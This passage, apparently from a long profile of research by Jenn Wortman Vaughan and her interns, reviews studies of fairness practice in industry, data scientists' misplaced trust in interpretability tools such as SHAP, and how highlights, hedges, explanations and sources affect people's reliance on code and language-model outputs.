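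Existing methods also usually required each person's race, gender or other sensitive details, which many teams didn't have. School rules and privacy law, for example, typically keep companies from collecting these details about American pupils. Of the respondents who answered a question about this, 70% said tools that worked without each person's details would be very or extremely useful. One hiring team had built a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it.

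The standard measures of fairness suited decisions about who gets a job or is released from jail better than they suited chatbots and image search, where the harm may be a stereotype. One captioning system often labeled female doctors as nurses. Its team replaced "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional", which solved the problem without making the model fairer.

Many practitioners had little support from their employers. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Teams often learned of serious problems from customers or the press.

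Holstein and colleagues found participants through contacts and approached teams that had already had bad publicity, so the interviewees were probably more concerned about fairness than most. The survey asked many questions only of people for whom they were relevant. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole, and it is easy for a respondent to call an imaginary tool useful. The interviews are stronger evidence, because they revealed problems that the researchers had not thought to ask about.

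The project also challenged the mentors' own assumptions. Dudík and Wallach had just co-written a method for making classifiers fairer, and Wallach said the team had expected to find practitioners working on predictive models. She also said the four senior authors learned about qualitative research from their intern. Wortman Vaughan said the project made her face the messiness she had been able to leave out of her theory, since "responsible AI is really all about the messes". In early 2019, the five of them and three others taught a tutorial on the obstacles to fairness in industry.

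Holstein has since joined the faculty at Carnegie Mellon. Holstein's student Wesley Hanwen Deng applied the same approach to industry researchers during a 2023 internship with Wortman Vaughan. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 industry researchers about possible harms from their research. How the researchers dealt with possible harms depended on their relations with product teams, company cultures that favor speed, misconceptions about societal impact, and the lack of practical support.

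Deng and colleagues worked with these researchers and 16 specialists to design a form for assessing harms, which 15 research interns then tried for a week. The trial revealed strengths and weaknesses in the form, but it was too small and short to show whether such a form changes what companies release.

### Data scientists and the charts they trusted

Harmanpreet Kaur, like Holstein, was already an HCI researcher when she came from Michigan in 2019. She studied people who, unlike the participants in the apartment study, build models for a living. *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, appeared at CHI in 2020 and received an honorable mention. Like the fairness study, it began with interviews and ended with a survey.

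Wortman Vaughan told Radical AI that the aim was to see whether interpretability tools could make data scientists suspicious when they should be. She called herself a natural pessimist whose training as a theorist had taught her to poke holes in arguments. On this account, her background in theory gave her a reason to test the tools, which she did with methods from HCI.

Kaur and colleagues chose two widely used tools, InterpretML and SHAP. InterpretML is Microsoft's software for generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up separate contributions from each input, so a user can plot the effect of an input such as age as a single curve. SHAP explains the predictions of models too complex to read directly. It divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory.

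Suppose a model gives an unknown person a 20% chance of a high income. Adding the person's age raises this to 30%, adding only the fact that they have a degree raises it to 40%, and adding both raises it to 60%. The degree contributes 20 points if it is added before age and 30 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The same calculation gives age 15 points, and the two values add up to the full 40-point rise.

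Six data scientists first described the problems they faced in their work. Kaur and colleagues then built similar problems into a task based on 1994 US census records, in which a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, and predicted income then spiked at that age.

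Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each used one of the tools to explore the data and the model. Only four noticed anything wrong with the ages, and only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of doubt counted. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

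The survey used responses from 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This made people less confident in the model, but few voiced suspicions about it. The researchers found no difference between the two groups in how ready people thought the model was for use. Overall, about two-thirds rated it as ready.

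When asked what the score on a chart meant, no more than 5.6% of participants answered accurately for any chart, and around half showed no understanding. Some mistook the score for the model's prediction.

The comments suggest several reasons for the misplaced trust. People were impressed that the tool produced a chart at all, or assumed that popular public software must be sound. Some invented a story to make an odd result seem reasonable. Others ignored the explanation and relied on their experience with similar accuracy figures. Two of the 11 people in the first study trusted their tool too little and largely gave up on it when it didn't explain enough.

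More experienced people read the charts better and were less willing to put the model into use, though the researchers had not planned to test this correlation. GAM users also read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, but the two tools explained different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tool. Some of the researchers had a stake in the results, since Rich Caruana had helped develop GAMs for machine learning and InterpretML was their employer's product.

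The survey's participants could not explore the data, and the researchers discarded 56 of 253 responses because they contained gibberish or repeated text. Some of the remaining respondents may also have been careless, which would exaggerate how badly data scientists understand these tools. But the 11 people the researchers watched in person made similar mistakes.

Kaur and colleagues thanked Poursabzi-Sangdeh, among others, for feedback. Kaur later worked with Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and the former intern David Alvarez-Melis on a framework for explanations modeled on the ones people give each other. Wortman Vaughan sat on Kaur's doctoral committee at Michigan in 2023, and Kaur then joined the computer science faculty at the University of Minnesota.

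### Explanations since 2020

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), a critique of SHAP, cites Kaur's findings as evidence that data scientists lack a clear idea of what SHAP's results mean. It also cites an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. SHAP itself may therefore be part of the problem, in which case better tutorials would not be enough.

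*InstaSHAP* (2025) offers a practical way to check one of Kaur's two kinds of tool with the other. A data scientist trains a GAM on the same data as the complex model. If the GAM is as accurate, SHAP's explanations are generally trustworthy for that data, but if it is much less accurate, they may be misleading.

In the invented example, age alone raises the chance of a high income by 10 points and a degree alone raises it by 20, but together they raise it by 40. SHAP splits the extra 10 points equally between them, so the two scores don't show that the inputs interact. A basic GAM can't represent such interactions, so a large gap in accuracy is a sign that they matter. According to *InstaSHAP*, the gap is extremely large for practical tasks with images and language, which are the main tasks of today's best-known AI systems.

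*Position* (2026), published in July, argues that explainability research still needs firmer foundations before it produces more ad hoc methods. It includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. Nine of them used only models that are interpretable by design, and the paper reports the other 34 respondents' answers about explanation methods. The survey is too small to show how common either approach is.

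The same paper used a language model to classify recent conference papers on explainability. About 19% of those from three leading machine learning conferences, and 27% of those from a leading language conference, were classified as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. The apartment and census studies instead showed people a price formula or a chart of input scores, so their results may not apply to this kind of research.

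## Helena Vasconcelos and Sunnie Kim: how people rely on AI that writes code and answers questions

Helena Vasconcelos and Sunnie Kim, who interned with Wortman Vaughan in 2022 and 2023, studied what helps people notice mistakes in a language model's output. The models in the speed-dating and apartment experiments gave a single prediction for each case, but a language model produces longer text, such as a piece of code or a paragraph of medical information, and parts of it may be wrong.

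### Measuring reliance

If an AI system answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets three wrong, a user who accepts every answer gets seven right, but one who reverses only the three wrong answers gets all ten right.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall agreement | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 7 |
| Accepts only the right answers | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 10 |
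| Accepts the wrong answers and four right ones | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 70% | 4 |

The last two users agree with the system equally often, though one relies on it perfectly and the other badly. A study should therefore report both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. A comparison group without the system also helps, because some people would have reached the same answers by themselves.

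### Which code to check

Vasconcelos worked on tools that complete code for programmers as a Stanford undergraduate. These tools make mistakes, and one proposed remedy was to highlight the parts of the code that the model was least certain about. OpenAI already offered this as an option on its website, but nobody seemed to have tested whether it helped. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared this highlighting with an alternative in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*.

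A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The existing method highlighted tokens with a low probability. But a low probability may only mean that the model had several good options, as when it names a variable. A model can also give a high probability to a mistake. The alternative was to highlight the tokens a programmer would be most likely to change or delete.

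An invented line of code shows the difference. It is the last step of a program that converts a number to base 7, and the "0" is a mistake that adds a zero to every result:

`return digits + "0"`

Suppose the model gave `return` a probability of 0.6, because it could have started the line in other ways, and gave `"0"` a probability of 0.95. With the study's cutoff of 0.694, the first method highlights `return`, which doesn't need changing. Suppose also that five of the six programmers who corrected this code deleted the `"0"`. The second method highlights whatever at least four of the six changed, so it marks the `"0"`, which is the actual mistake.

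Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, made this same mistake when the researchers gave it the base 7 exercise in June 2022. They had nine programmers correct its code for a set of exercises, with six programmers working on each exercise. They used the corrections to build a simple "edit model", then chose the cutoffs so that each method highlighted about 200 characters across three exercises.

Another 30 programmers, all employees of a large American technology company, did the three exercises, starting from Codex's faulty code. Each saw no highlights in one exercise, low-probability highlights in another and edit-model highlights in the third, in random order. They had ten minutes per exercise and could test their code at any time.

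| Measure (average) | No highlights | Low probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit model than with low-probability highlights. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant. The time limit probably reduced the measured difference, since 70% of programmers ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with the edit model. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly between conditions.

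The edit model's highlights also changed what people worked on. Programmers altered 64.7% of the tokens it marked, compared with 46.5% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. They mostly ignored the low-probability highlights, altering 26.1% of those tokens with highlighting and 23.2% without. One participant said that these highlights were often on things the model "had gotten right".

This was a best case for the edit model, because the researchers built it from corrections to the same code that participants later saw. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code. It would also learn only from mistakes that programmers catch, so it would miss the ones that nobody notices.

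Highlights can't mark code that is missing. Deleting the extra "0" made the base 7 program pass the tests but left one special case unhandled. Eight of the 30 programmers submitted this incomplete version, in similar proportions with and without highlights, but those with the edit model did so sooner. Several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore warned that people might over-rely on the highlights instead of the code.

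The paper lists Wortman Vaughan and three Microsoft colleagues, Gagan Bansal, Adam Fourney and Q. Vera Liao, as equal contributors. Bansal had already led research on how people use an AI's confidence and explanations, so Vasconcelos was learning about overreliance from him as well as from Wortman Vaughan.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim was a doctoral student at Princeton under Olga Russakovsky, who leads the university's Visual AI Lab. Her internship project was also about uncertainty, this time expressed in ordinary language. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked whether people check an answer more carefully when it begins with a hedge, and whether the wording of the hedge matters.

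The 404 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers had adapted from answers Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI, and everyone could search the internet.

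| Measure | No hedges | First person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly changed all four measures compared with no hedges. The impersonal ones generally had weaker effects, none of them significant in this comparison. People became less willing to depend on the system, but neither kind of hedge changed how competent or honest they thought it was.

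The gain in accuracy came mainly from questions the AI answered wrong. In the first-person group, people were correct 52.0% of the time when the AI's wrong answer had a hedge and 43.6% when it didn't. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. The impersonal hedge lowered accuracy on right answers more, from 94.8% to 83.1%, and raised it on wrong ones from 32.8% to 48.0%. Kim and colleagues had not planned this analysis, which they modeled on a paper by Valerie Chen, another of Wortman Vaughan's interns.

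Hedges reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI were correct 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who saw its answers without hedges. Nearly everyone without AI searched the internet, while only about a fifth of those who saw answers without hedges did. The group without AI also finished faster.

*Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study of trivia questions, found much larger effects of wording than Kim's study did. People relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those introduced with "I am certain it's". After the hedge, Kim's participants saw a full paragraph with links, which may have reassured them.

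The researchers discarded 38% of the responses, under rules set beforehand, because of poor data quality on Mechanical Turk. They also warned that people might behave differently when asking about their own symptoms. They advised companies to test any wording on users before adopting it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim continued this work at Princeton with Russakovsky and Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies explanation, and with Liao and Wortman Vaughan at Microsoft. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, to answer factual and mathematical questions.

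ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they still agreed with it in nine. It gave no answer in the remaining case. Asking ChatGPT to explain itself or try again rarely helped. In a second round with such prompts, participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases.

Participants became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, for example by saying that Paris had hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo and also that each had hosted two. Checking sources also helped them find errors. One person accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about a Go board, then looked at the sources and found that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

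The researchers then tested these features on 308 people recruited through Prolific, another crowdsourcing site. Each person answered eight obscure yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictional system whose answers came from GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The explanation was a paragraph of supporting facts, which might not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

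| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, showing people the apartment model's formula had not protected them from its mistakes. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

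Sources seem to have helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people were correct 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. That comparison is less reliable than the main one because people chose whether to click, and more careful people may have clicked more often. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and fake or irrelevant ones might make a wrong answer look more credible.

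Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the 16 people in the first study had reacted similarly to contradictions, and 19 participants in the experiment gave contradictions as a reason for disagreeing.

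### What better models would change

All these studies used models that are now old. People's reactions to a hedge or a list of links may not have changed much, but the best way to present an answer also depends on how often the system is right. Kim and colleagues deliberately made Theta wrong half the time, a far higher error rate than the best systems had even then.

Their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose the system is right a fraction *a* of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. The share of correct final answers is then

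- 0.734*a* + 0.318(1 − *a*) with sources only, and
- 0.799*a* + 0.231(1 − *a*) with both sources and an explanation.

The two are equal when *a* is about 0.57. Below that, sources alone are better, because they reduce overreliance the most. Above it, adding an explanation gives more correct answers, because people accept more of the right ones. If the system were right 90% of the time, people would get about 69% correct with sources only, 74% with both, and 90% by accepting every answer.

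With a very accurate system, then, these participants would lose more correct answers to underreliance than to overreliance. In practice, people would probably learn to trust such a system more, which would make its rare mistakes harder to catch. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they aren't in medicine.

### The objection from decision theory

Alex Kale, whom Wortman Vaughan's CV lists as an intern in 2021 and who is now at the University of Chicago, helped write a criticism of experiments like these. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision.

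If the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain, taking an umbrella may be the right decision even if the day turns out dry. To judge the decision fairly, a researcher should compare it with the best choice given the forecast, not with how the weather turned out. Participants in a study need to know their options, how the researcher will score them, and how likely each outcome is given what they can see. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only ten of those gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

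Suppose the user with ten answers knows that seven are right but not which ones, and would otherwise have to guess. Accepting all ten gives seven correct answers, while guessing gives five on average. Accepting everything is therefore the best decision, yet this user's overreliance rate is 100% by the usual measure.

The objection applies to Kim's experiments. Participants in the second one didn't know that Theta was right only half the time, and they received no feedback that could have shown them. Both experiments paid a flat fee, so participants couldn't tell how much effort a correct answer was worth. In the medical experiment, the hedges appeared at random, regardless of whether an answer was right. Someone who knew this would have ignored them, but participants reasonably took them as a warning and checked more.

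The experiments don't show that people were irrational to accept wrong answers. But Kim and colleagues defined overreliance as accepting a wrong answer, even if accepting it was reasonable, and a wrong medical answer can do harm either way. Their main results compare ways of presenting the same answers, and a company choosing between them needs to know which leads to fewer mistakes. People who use chatbots don't usually know the error rate for their kind of question either.

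This reply is only a partial answer, because Hullman and colleagues also apply their standard to comparisons between displays. They reason that participants who have to guess the goal or the system's accuracy may in effect be solving different problems. A list of sources might change those guesses as well as help people check the answer, so the results might be different for users who know how accurate the system is. A follow-up could test this by telling participants the error rate and paying them for each correct answer.

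Vasconcelos's study is less vulnerable to this objection. The programmers could test whether their code worked, and the main finding, that they worked faster with one kind of highlight than with another, doesn't depend on calling anyone's decisions flawed. Kim and colleagues also seem to have discussed the objection with Jessica Hullman, its lead author, since they thanked her for talking with them about the medical experiment.

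### From reliance to agency

Researchers can count right and wrong answers only for tasks that have them. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their yes-or-no questions could not show how people would use AI for other tasks, such as writing an article. Wortman Vaughan has since worked on that kind of task with Sachita Nishal, Mina Lee and Nicholas Diakopoulos. Their paper is about writing tools for science journalists, and they presented an early version at a CHI workshop in 2025.

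Their subject is agency, roughly the control people keep over their own work. A journalist could check every sentence a tool suggests and accept only the accurate ones, but the suggestions could still determine what the story is about.
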